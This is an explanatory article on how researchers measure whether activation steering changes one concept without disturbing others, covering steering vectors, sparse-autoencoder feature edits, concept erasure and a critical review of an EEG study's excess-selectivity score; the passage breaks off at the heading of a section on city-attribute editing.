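# Measuring how selectively activation steering changes a concept

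## What selective steering means

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a neural network's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. The experimenter picks a target concept, such as flattery in a chatbot's answers or signs of disease in a brain recording, finds where the network represents it, and edits the network's internal numbers to strengthen or weaken it. Steering is selective to the extent that it changes the target and leaves other concepts unchanged. Edits often change other concepts too, so much of the work is measuring these side effects and deciding what researchers can conclude from them about the network.

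### Activations, directions and probes

Most large models today are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A list of *d* numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, so activations have lengths and angles between them. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running list called the residual stream, where steering usually acts.

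Many researchers hold the linear representation hypothesis, which is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If rudeness has such a direction, the activations for rude text would lie further along it than those for polite text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a substantial part of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools. All the tools below rely on it to some degree.

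A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a concept from activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from examples with and without the concept and fits a direction β and an offset *b*. In the notation of Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, the probe assigns to an activation vector λ the probability

P(concept present) = σ(β · λ + *b*),

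where the dot product β · λ measures how far λ extends along β, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A common grade for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one: 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

A concept counts as encoded if a specified probe reaches a specified score. This is a modest claim. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a network's features into six levels and places a successful probe near the bottom. To support a claim near the top, a researcher has to intervene on the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

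### Adding a vector, fixing a feature

The simplest steering vector comes from two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues (2023) ran a model on one prompt with the desired property and another with its opposite, such as "love" and "hate". They subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text.

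A single pair carries a good deal of accident with it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds. Both halves of a pair held the same multiple-choice question, followed once by the answer letter that displays a behaviour and once by the letter that does not, so that most of what the two halves share cancels:

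*v* = average over pairs of [*a*(question, positive answer) − *a*(question, negative answer)],

with *a* the activations at one layer. This is a difference-of-means vector. Steering then replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *m*·*v* at every token after the user's prompt. The multiplier *m* is the steering strength, and a negative *m* weakens the behaviour. The recipe has lasted: *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simple and well-supported choice.

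Another route starts from a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a very large stock. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *b*.

Here *z*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* on this input, and *w*ᵢ is that feature's direction in activation space. Researchers don't label the features in advance but find out afterwards which inputs activate each one.

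With an SAE, a researcher can fix a feature's value and then decode the features back into activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) do this to models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record from the scalp. They select the features most aligned with a concept such as "abnormal", set each to its average value in normal recordings, and decode. Their steering strength is the share of features they fix. The decoder never rebuilds activations exactly, so this edit can add reconstruction error to the intended change. To avoid this error, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds the feature's direction *w*ᵢ to the activations, like any other steering vector.

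In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features typically respond to a single concept, but that steering one feature often changes many concepts. This complicates the usual argument that an SAE direction should be more selective than a difference of means. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) argues that a direction built from a few features specific to one behaviour should change fewer unrelated attributes than a dense average does.

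### Target, off-target concepts and general ability

Park and colleagues illustrate the ideal with the unfinished sentence "He is my". A language model spreads its next-word probability over "father", "friend" and other candidates. Suppose the target is the change from male to female. A perfectly selective edit moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" exactly where it was. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same requirement as an equation,

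Pr(*z* | ℓ + α·ℓ*ₘ*) = Pr(*z* | ℓ),

where ℓ is the activation vector, ℓ*ₘ* the direction for the target *m*, α any positive strength and *z* some other attribute. The requirement covers only attributes that are causally separable from the target, meaning that they can take any value whatever value the target takes. Nobody can ask an edit to turn a text into French and leave it in English.

An evaluation therefore has to measure changes in the target concept, in named off-target concepts, and in general ability. Global degradation is a loss of general performance that affects target and unrelated abilities alike.

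A high target score is compatible with any result on the other two. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, Panickssery and colleagues' hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78 at a multiplier of 1. An edit that affected only hallucination could produce that increase, but so could one that weakened the model's knowledge of facts in general. The team therefore tested ability separately, on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found no significant loss. Larger multipliers did reduce the quality of free-written text, so the team capped the multiplier. Neither check would detect an off-target change in character, though, such as the model becoming sycophantic.

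The length of an edit doesn't predict how much damage it does either. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares six edits of nearly equal length, each along the sum of three SAE feature directions. One edit produced the target behaviour, placeholder text, in 7 of 72 outputs, and a detector flagged 4.2% of its outputs as degenerate. The other five produced no placeholder text in 360 outputs, but the detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of their outputs. An experimenter who measured only placeholder text would have concluded that those five edits had no effect.

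Off-target change also has to be measured relative to target change, because a stronger edit tends to change everything more. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of heart recordings, divides the root-mean-square off-target change by the absolute target change, and compares methods at equal target effect. By that ratio, edits to SAE features were more selective than edits to the models' own coordinates in all five models. This is some evidence that SAE features make it easier to change one concept without changing others, although the result rests on sets of only 5 to 15 eligible concepts out of 49.

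### Two directions that overlap

Steering one concept can also move another. Suppose the target concept has direction A and an off-target concept has direction B, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them (an angle of about 53 degrees). Because both have length 1, their dot product is also 0.6. The reading of a concept is the dot product of the activations with its direction, so adding 2 units of A shifts the reading along A by 2 × (A · A) = 2 and the reading along B by 2 × (A · B) = 1.2. The off-target reading moves 60% as far as the target reading, even though the edit was aimed only at A. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call this shift along a non-target direction the collateral change.

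Subtracting B's part from A fixes this and gives the new vector A′ = A − 0.6B. Its dot product with B is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so adding A′ does not move B. Its dot product with A is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so adding A′ moves the target by only 0.64, compared with 1 for adding A.

| Edit | Length of the edit | Shift along A | Shift along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × A | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 × A′ | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0 |
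| 3.125 × A′ | 2.5 | 2.00 | 0 |

To restore the full target effect, the experimenter has to multiply A′ by 3.125, which makes the edit a quarter longer than the original. For a cosine of *c*, A′ keeps 1 − *c*² of the effect. At a cosine of 0.9 that is 0.19, and the restored edit is about 2.3 times as long as the original. Longer edits are more likely to cause general damage, so protecting B can make the model worse in other ways.

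Measured overlaps can be much smaller than 0.6. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports that in SleepFM-2, a model of overnight sleep recordings, the mean cosine was 0.20 between concepts of the same group, such as two sleep stages, and 0.04 between concepts of different groups. At 0.20, the repair reduces the effect by 4%. These are averages, and individual pairs may overlap far more. The repair also protects only the concepts whose directions the experimenter knows. Protecting each additional direction can remove more of A, and if the protected directions together span A, nothing remains to steer with.

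The cosine between two concepts depends on how the space is measured. Stretching the space along one axis changes the angle between them, though the network behaves as before. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", which corrects for the covariance of the model's output vectors so that independent concepts tend to be nearly perpendicular. Two concepts can then overlap on the ordinary measure but be nearly separate on the corrected one, so researchers have to run the edit and check which concepts it changes.

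### Where entanglement comes from

A concept is entangled when a probe can read it but the tested intervention cannot change it without also changing another concept. Co-occurrence in the data, overlap between directions, and what later layers compute can each cause this. The example of A and B covers only overlap, because it takes the directions as given and measures both concepts where the edit is made.

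A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. According to the theory of superposition, which Shi and colleagues review, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a reading along one also picks up the features whose directions overlap with it.

Co-occurrence can produce the same cosine even when the network's directions for the two concepts are perpendicular. Suppose disease and old age each add one unit along their own direction when present, and 85% of the diseased patients in a dataset are old, against 10% of the healthy ones. The difference of means is then one unit of disease plus 0.75 units of old age. Its length is 1.25, and its cosine with old age is 0.75 / 1.25, or 0.6 again. This time, subtracting the old-age part leaves a vector that moves disease exactly as far as before, because the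 part removed, 0.36 of the squared length, was entirely old age. A dataset with the same proportion of old patients in both groups would have given this vector directly. The problem is harder if the network itself has learned one shared feature for both concepts from unbalanced training data, because no choice of examples will then separate them.

Later layers add effects that no angle at the edited layer can predict. They compute new quantities from the altered activations, so a concept that is unchanged at the edited layer can still change in later ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering behaviour A may amplify behaviour B while steering B suppresses A. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so overlap alone cannot explain this difference. Even the last step of a language model, the softmax function that turns scores into word probabilities, can make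 an edit that looks selective affect other concepts. Park and colleagues show that an edit from male to female can raise the probability of "friend" as it shifts the output towards "mother", and they derive the edit that minimises such leakage for softmax outputs.

### Three verdicts

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues sort the concepts in their EEG models into three groups, which serve well beyond brain recordings.

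A concept is *selectively steerable* if a probe reads it well and the edit weakens it much faster than it weakens the off-target concept. It is *encoded but entangled* if a probe reads it well but the edit weakens the off-target concept along with it. It is *not encoded* if the probe barely beats chance even before the edit, so there is nothing to remove and the steering test is uninformative. To separate the first two groups, the team computes an excess-selectivity score, which compares the edit with an edit to randomly chosen features.

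Each verdict depends on the methods used to reach it. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues set the cutoff for the third group at an AUROC of 0.7 and use the more careful phrase "weakly encoded", since a probe at 0.69 still ranks 69% of pairs correctly and a more flexible probe might do better. A finding of entanglement means that one intervention failed to change the concept selectively, and another might succeed. In SleepFM-2, the share of concept-aligned SAE features tied to more than one group of concepts fell steadily as the dictionary widened, so part of the apparent mixing came from a small dictionary rather than the model.

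Calling a concept "selectively steerable" is a claim only about the off-target concepts that were tested. If a study uses a single off-target probe and its reading collapses along with the target reading, the two concepts may be tied to each other, or the edit may have damaged the whole representation. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call the second kind of edit a "wrecking ball". Distinguishing the two cases requires readings for more concepts or a separate test of general ability.

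### Erasing a concept to see what survives

The logic of these tests comes from work on concept erasure that predates current steering methods. Concept erasure removes one concept from a representation and tries to keep the rest. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the activations' component along the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats.

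*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses erasure to test whether a network relies on a property. If it does, removing the property should reduce the network's accuracy. The paper tests BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, and compares each removal with the removal of equally many random directions. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12.3%, while the random removal lowered it to 56.5%. The information therefore mattered, but a good part of the damage was not specific to it. Removing labels of grammatical dependency lowered accuracy to 7.1%, and removing the same number of random directions, 738, did nearly as much harm, lowering it to 12.3%.

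A second control tested whether the removal had also erased other information. The team gave the model the lost labels again and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, which suggests that removing the dependency labels had destroyed something else as well. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information did not impair word prediction. BERT encoded the property but did not use it at that point in the network, a case that none of the three verdicts covers.

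Later erasure methods changed the activations less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, whose later rounds did little more than random projections would. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation, so linear erasure succeeds when the difference-of-means vector is zero. Their method uses the affine edit (a linear map plus a constant shift) that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations.

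The smallest edit may not be the most selective. LEACE minimises how far activations move, but even a small move can lie along a direction that another concept shares. Its guarantee also concerns a classifier's average loss, whereas the EEG verdicts are based on AUROC, which measures ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal, so a probe can rank examples better than chance even after LEACE has completely erased the concept by its own standard.

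## Brain-recording models: three outcomes of trying to suppress a clinical concept

EEG changes with age, and some disorders are more common in old patients, so a model that reads EEG can flag a recording as abnormal because it shows signs of age rather than illness. One way to check for this is to suppress age inside the model and see whether the signs of illness remain. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues ran this test on three EEG models, along with the reverse test and similar tests for sex and medication.

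### The models and the recordings

All three models are transformers first trained on unlabelled recordings. SleepFM learned to match brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals from the same stretch of sleep. REVE learned to fill in hidden stretches of EEG, and LaBraM learned to predict the spectrum (the signal's strength at each frequency) of hidden stretches. Each token represents one second of recording.

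| Model | Hours of pretraining data | Layers | Activations per token | AUROC for abnormality after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 585,000 | 3 | 128 | 0.954 |
| REVE | 60,000 | 22 | 512 | 0.944 |
| LaBraM | 2,500 | 12 | 200 | 0.939 |

The last column reflects a second round of training, in which the team fine-tuned each model to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. The steering experiments use these fine-tuned versions.

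The recordings come from 3,036 patients in Kenya. Staff at 29 sites made them with a smartphone-based device from BrainCapture, a company that employs several of the researchers. *Clinical Feasibility of Smartphone-based EEG in Kenya* (Lehn-Schiøler, Enkhtsetseg and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists judged 30.2% of the recordings abnormal, and that about three quarters of those contained epileptiform activity, the sharp discharges typical of epilepsy. A short survey at each recording collected the patient's age, sex and medication. The steering study could therefore use five concepts: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication.

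### Fixing features and reading two probes

The team trained SAEs on every layer. These SAEs keep a fixed number of features active for each token and set the rest to zero. The team's main SleepFM example uses a dictionary of 1,024 features, 64 of which are active at a time. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUROC for abnormality by at most 0.017 in any layer of any model, so the dictionaries preserve nearly all the information needed for that task. This check did not cover age, sex or medication.

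For each target concept, the experiment runs as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept from a layer's activations, and take its direction *v*, scaled to length 1.
2. Rank the SAE features by |*v* · *w*ᵢ|, where *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Because of the absolute value, a feature that counts strongly against the concept ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.
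3. Choose a fraction *f* and take that share of features from the top of the ranking. Set each one to its average value in the group the edit aims at, such as normal recordings when the target concept is abnormality.
4. Decode the features back into activations.
5. Score the result with two linear probes, one for the target concept and one for an off-target concept. The team trained both probes on decoded but unedited activations and then froze them.
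6. Repeat for larger and larger *f*, from 0 (no edit) to 1 (every feature fixed).

When abnormality is the target, the off-target concept is age. For the other four targets, it is abnormality.

A fixed feature has the same value in every recording, so it no longer helps to tell recordings apart. In a linear probe, it adds the same constant to every recording's score. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that AUROC ignores such a constant because it depends only on the order of the scores. The AUROC curves would look the same if the team had fixed the features at zero or at the average for abnormal recordings, as long as every recording got the same values. The curves therefore measure how much information about a concept the edit removes, but not whether the edit makes an abnormal recording look normal.

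For that second question, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues trained a small network to turn activations back into a spectrum. They applied it to activations from SleepFM's second layer for an abnormal adult recording. The recording had too much slow-wave power and a weakened peak in the alpha rhythm, which is roughly 8 to 12 Hz and prominent in healthy people at rest. After the team fixed 164 features, or 16% of the dictionary, the spectrum matched that of normal recordings all the way from 0.5 to 45 Hz.

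Some of this match was inevitable, because fixing every feature at its normal average makes any recording decode to the same "normal" spectrum. The more interesting result is that fixing 16% of the features was enough. The same plot for 164 randomly chosen features would show how much of the match depends on the ranking. The decoder also recovers the strength of each frequency but not its timing, so it cannot reproduce the sharp spikes of epilepsy, the most common abnormality in this dataset.

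### From two curves to one score

Each experiment produces two curves, which show how the target AUROC and the off-target AUROC fall as *f* grows. If the edit is selective, the target curve drops early and the off-target curve stays high for longer. The team measures this by the area between them:

Δ = ∫₀¹ [AUROC(off-target, *f*) − AUROC(target, *f*)] d*f*.

This area can be large or small for reasons unrelated to the ranking. One concept may start with a higher AUROC than the other, or may be more fragile under any kind of edit. The team therefore repeats the experiment with the features in random order and subtracts the average result:

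Δ̃ = Δ(ranked order) − E[Δ(random order)],

where E denotes the average over random orders. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call Δ̃ the excess selectivity.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the experimenter measures both probes at five values of *f*.

| | *f* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked order: target | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
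| Ranked order: off-target | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Ranked order: gap | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Random order: target | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Random order: off-target | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Random order: gap | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |

The estimated area is the sum of the average gaps over each interval, multiplied by the interval width of 0.25. In ranked order, the four averages are 0.085, 0.24, 0.205 and 0.075, which sum to 0.605, so the area is 0.605 × 0.25 = 0.151. In random order, the same calculation gives −0.039. The random area is negative because the target probe starts out better than the off-target probe and keeps a small lead until the end. The excess selectivity is 0.151 − (−0.039) = 0.190.

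Now suppose that the ranked edit damages both concepts.

| | *f* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Off-target | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |

The target probe loses half of its advantage over chance by *f* = 0.25, but the off-target probe falls just as fast. Someone who looked at the target probe alone might therefore think the edit worked. The area is −0.036, and the excess selectivity is −0.036 + 0.039 = 0.003, or practically zero.

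### Which concepts the edit could isolate

Two numbers determine how a concept is classified. The first is the target probe's AUROC before any edit, which must be at least 0.7. The second is the excess selectivity, which is high for a selectively steerable concept and near zero for an entangled one. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues name the following cases.

| Outcome | Target concept | Model and layer | Off-target concept |
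|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively steerable | Abnormality | SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Age |
| Selectively steerable | Age | SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Abnormality |
| Selectively steerable | Anti-seizure medication | LaBraM, layer 12 | Abnormality |
| Encoded but entangled | Abnormality | REVE, all representative layers | Age |
| Encoded but entangled ("wrecking ball") | Psychiatric medication | SleepFM, layer 1 | Abnormality |
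| Encoded but entangled ("wrecking ball") | Age | LaBraM, layer 4 | Abnormality |
| Weakly encoded | Sex | All three models | Abnormality |

The same concept can fall into different groups depending on the model and layer being edited. Age is selectively steerable in two layers of SleepFM, but in the fourth layer of LaBraM, trying to remove it also suppresses abnormality. Abnormality is selectively steerable in SleepFM but entangled in REVE, even though all three models detect it about equally well. A model's accuracy on a concept therefore doesn't indicate how easily an edit can isolate that concept.

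The models differ in pretraining data, training method, depth and width, and three models are too few to separate the effects of these differences on the outcomes. Their dictionaries also differ in size, because each size is a multiple of the number of activations. At the same multiple, REVE's dictionary has four times as many features as SleepFM's.

The paper also gives no number for a "high" excess, so the boundary between "steerable" and "entangled" is imprecise. It describes a middle range of moderate selectivity, in which the target falls faster than under random order but the off-target concept also falls to some extent. Two researchers could classify the same score in this range differently.

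### Whether age and pathology are entangled

In SleepFM's second and third layers, the edit could suppress either age or abnormality faster than the other, so the two concepts could be separated in that model. The evidence for entanglement comes from LaBraM's fourth layer, where removing age damaged abnormality, and from REVE, where the edit could not isolate abnormality from age. The paper's abstract gives age and pathology as an example of entanglement, where "it is impossible to suppress one concept without corrupting the other", but the results support this at most for this method in LaBraM's fourth layer and in REVE.

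Other EEG research suggests that part of the link between age and pathology lies in the signal itself. An EEG spectrum has peaks, such as the alpha rhythm, on top of a smooth background that falls off towards higher frequencies. The shape of this background changes with both age and disease. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, flattened the background in recordings from an American hospital collection and measured how much worse models became at detecting abnormality. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on normal and on abnormal recordings) fell by 0.057 for REVE and 0.075 for LaBraM.

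Abnormal patients in that collection were older than normal ones, so the models might have used the background only as a clue to age. To check, Bindra and Panwar paired each abnormal patient with a normal patient of the same sex and within five years of the same age, which gave 921 pairs. Flattening still mattered in these pairs, so age did not explain the whole effect. The loss from flattening went from 0.160 to 0.148 for a simple linear classifier, and from 0.097 to 0.087, from 0.070 to 0.082, and from 0.129 to 0.213 for three small neural networks. The background evidently carries information about both age and illness, so an edit that removes a model's representation of it would probably weaken both concepts.

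That makes separation difficult, though there is reason to think it possible in principle. Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Brain age revisited*, trained a network to estimate people's age from normal EEGs, with an average error of 6.6 years, then applied it to normal and abnormal recordings. The gap between estimated and real age differed by about 4 years between normal and abnormal patients, and by about 7.5 years in a second comparison of patients with repeated recordings. But in the two groups of patients whose recordings changed over time from normal to abnormal, or the other way round, the gap changed by only 0.46 and 1.35 years, and neither change was statistically significant.

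The groups had only 133 and 136 patients, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that age and pathology are correlated mainly because of differences between people's brains, and much less because falling ill makes a person's EEG look older or younger. Editing a patient's recording from abnormal to normal imitates a change within one person, so it is reasonable to expect a good edit to leave the age reading nearly unchanged.

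In the Kenyan dataset, the label "abnormal" covers two kinds of abnormality with different age patterns. According to *Clinical Feasibility of Smartphone-based EEG in Kenya*, epileptiform abnormalities were most common in children aged 4 to 9, at 33.1%, and occurred in 14% to 21% of adults. Other abnormalities, such as slowing, were most common in people aged 60 or over, at 19.2%, compared with 3% to 9% in younger groups. When a study merges the two, their opposite age trends partly cancel. Age could then look separable from abnormality in general while remaining tied to slowing. Separate probes for the two kinds of abnormality would test this, as would repeating the steering experiment on age-matched pairs of patients.

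### What a score near zero can mean

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues interpret an excess near zero as a sign of a "wrecking ball". But the score subtracts one loss from another, so it can be near zero even when nothing has collapsed. Regrouping the terms of the formula makes this visible. Let *T* be the area under the target curve and *O* the area under the off-target curve. Then

Δ̃ = [*T*(random) − *T*(ranked)] + [*O*(ranked) − *O*(random)].

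The first bracket measures how much faster the target falls in ranked order than in random order. The second measures how much better ranked order preserves the off-target concept. For the selective example above, the brackets are 0.180 and 0.010, so nearly all of the excess comes from the faster loss of the target. Ranked order preserves the off-target concept only slightly better than random order does.

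The table compares this with three other cases, measured against the same random curves. In the last case, fixing features has no effect on either probe until after *f* = 0.75, when both drop to chance.

| Invented case | Faster loss of target | Better survival of off-target | Excess selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective edit | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Both concepts collapse early | 0.133 | −0.130 | 0.003 |
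| Ranked order works exactly like random order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect until the very end | −0.090 | 0.085 | −0.005 |

The last three edits have almost the same score but behave very differently, and only one of them does indiscriminate damage. For psychiatric medication in SleepFM and age in LaBraM, the paper also plots the curves, which show both probes falling together. The verdict is less certain when a reader has only the score. Publishing the two brackets separately would solve the problem with no extra work, since the experimenter has already measured all four curves.

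A low excess for abnormality in REVE may mean that the concept is entangled with age, or that fine-tuning has spread abnormality over so many features that removing the best-aligned ones leaves plenty of others. In the second case, the target would fall about as slowly as it does when features are removed in random order, and the excess would be near zero even without any entanglement with age.

Even when both probes collapse, the damage might be limited to those two concepts. The team could check this by adding probes for the other three, or by testing the edited activations on a different task such as sleep staging.

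### Choices behind the verdicts

Testing only one off-target concept also weakens the findings that a concept can be steered selectively. Age in SleepFM counts as selectively steerable because abnormality survives the edit for longer, but the same edit might erase information about anti-seizure medication. The study also does not test for the clinic where each recording was made. One centre supplied 1,658 of the recordings, more than half, and if its patients or equipment differ from those elsewhere, the model could represent "clinic" as a concept that correlates with several of the others.

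The experiment's endpoint also affects the score. At *f* = 1, every feature has the same value in every recording, so all recordings decode to identical activations and every probe is at 0.5. Both concepts are therefore always lost by the end, and the score measures only which one disappears first. In practice, a user would pick one value of *f*. Suppose the target probe drops to 0.5 at *f* = 0.05, while the off-target probe stays at 0.85 until *f* = 0.20 and then collapses. Any *f* between these values gives a nearly perfect edit, but the area between the curves is only about 0.06, less than half of the 0.151 in the example above. Someone who wants to apply the edit would learn more from the best achievable trade-off, such as the off-target AUROC at the point where the target reaches 0.55.

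A fall in a frozen probe's AUROC can also overstate how much information the edit removed. The probe applies one fixed weighting to the activations, and some information may survive in a form that this weighting misses. A newly trained probe might still detect age after the edit, which would mean the suppression was incomplete. It might also still detect abnormality after an apparent wrecking-ball edit, which would mean the damage was smaller than it looked. The older erasure methods described earlier address incomplete suppression by training a new classifier after each removal.

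The probes also read the activations at the edited layer, so the experiment doesn't show how the edit affects later layers. An edit to SleepFM's second layer might leave abnormality readable there and still change the model's final diagnosis. To test whether steering changes the model's behaviour, the team would have to pass the edited activations through the rest of the network and record its output.

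Concepts get a steering verdict only if their probe clears an AUROC cut-off of 0.7. A cut-off makes sense because steering can hardly lower the AUROC of a probe that is already near chance, but the value of 0.7 is a convention, and it is hard to apply to rare concepts. Only 83 patients in the Kenyan dataset were on psychiatric medication, and the records list medication as unknown for 1,027. The team set aside a tenth of patients for testing, which would include about eight on psychiatric medication. With eight such patients against some 290 others, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so chance alone could put this concept above or below the cut-off.

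A probe can also pass a cut-off without having found the concept. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example from language models, using an object-colour task with only about eight possible answers. In all six models, the probe's top ten predictions included the correct answer at least 82% of the time, but a control probe trained on a version of the task with no real structure did at least as well. A fixed threshold would have produced six false positives. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues use this kind of control at an earlier stage, comparing each concept direction with 50 directions trained on random labels. A similar comparison could replace the 0.7 threshold.

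Fine-tuning makes all of these results harder to interpret, because abnormality is either the target or the off-target concept in every experiment. The team fine-tuned the models specifically to detect abnormality, so it is probably unusually prominent and represented by many features. That would make it harder to suppress as a target. It would also make it harder to disturb as an off-target concept, so edits aimed at age or medication would look more selective than in the pretrained model. This concern is strongest for the anti-seizure medication result, which comes from LaBraM's last layer, directly before the part of the network that outputs the diagnosis. Running the experiment on the pretrained models before fine-tuning would show how large the effect is.

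Finally, each verdict depends on the SAE. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary's size, training objective and random starting point all affect which features appear in it. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues chose their dictionary sizes by looking for many features tied to one concept and few dead ones (features that carry no information about any concept). They acknowledge that this may not give the best dictionary for steering, because fixing a feature that seems to respond to a single concept can still cause a collapse. They suggest choosing dictionaries directly by excess selectivity. Researchers who do this will need to measure the final score on patients they didn't use to choose the dictionary, or the score will be inflated.

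### Matching the size of the edit

The random-order control edits the same number of features as the ranked edit, but it may not change the activations by the same amount. Most SAE features are zero most of the time, so a random selection will include many whose removal changes little. Features that align well with a clinical concept may be active more often or have larger values. If so, the ranked edit is larger, and some of its effect would come from its size.

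In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (September 2026), Cao, Li and Zhu examined the common argument that if removing alpha waves from an EEG recording changes SAE features a lot, the features must represent alpha waves. They removed the band from 8 to 12 Hz and measured how much the features' activity changed on average. As a control, they removed an equally wide band from 30 to 34 Hz. They did this in 27 settings, combining three models (REVE, another EEG model called CBraMod, and an image model), three datasets and three depths in the network.

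Removing alpha changed the features 7.33 times as much as removing the control band, and it had the larger effect in all 27 settings. But EEG has far more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the recording itself 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. To make the comparison fair, the team mixed the more heavily edited version of each recording with the original until both edited versions differed from it by the same amount. The ratio then fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and the control band had the larger effect in 8 of the 27 settings.

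Most of the apparent preference for alpha was thus due to the size of the edit. The remaining preference varied by model. In REVE the ratio stayed above 1 in all nine settings, with a mean of 1.81, while in the image model it averaged 1.02. The test sets had only 2, 4 and 15 people. The study also used only one control band, so the remaining difference doesn't show that the features respond to alpha in particular. They might respond more to any low-frequency band than to one at 30 Hz.

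Cao and colleagues also found that the answer depends on how the size of an edit is measured. They tried dividing each result by the size of the edit afterwards, instead of matching the edits in advance. The ratio was 1.32 when they measured size by the change in the recorded signal, but 0.28 when they measured it by the amount of power removed. The lower ratio would suggest that the features respond less to alpha than to the control.

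The brain-recording experiment edits the recording, while the steering experiment edits activations, so the numbers don't carry over. The same problem arises in steering, but its effect on excess selectivity is more complicated because a bigger edit speeds up the loss of both concepts. Suppose that in the invented example the ranked edit immediately destroyed both concepts, with both probes at 0.5 from *f* = 0.25 onwards. The excess selectivity would be 0.033, even though the edit had no selectivity at all, because the target probe started higher and so fell further. If the off-target probe had started higher, the same collapse would have produced a negative score.

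This suggests that the SleepFM result for age is more secure than the one for abnormality. When age is the target, the off-target concept is abnormality, which the fine-tuned model probably predicts better than age. An oversized edit would then lower the score, so edit size alone is unlikely to explain the positive result for age. When abnormality is the target, an oversized edit would raise the score and could account for a small part of a positive result. A better control would use random sets of however many features it takes to move the activations as far as the ranked set does.

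## Changing one fact about a city: attribute-editing tests and their reliability

The EEG experiments did not test whether an edit changed the model's final output. This is easier to check in a language model, because an experimenter can edit its activations and then ask it questions. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to change one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, and check whether the model still answers correctly about the other attributes, such as the local language.

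### Moving Paris to Japan

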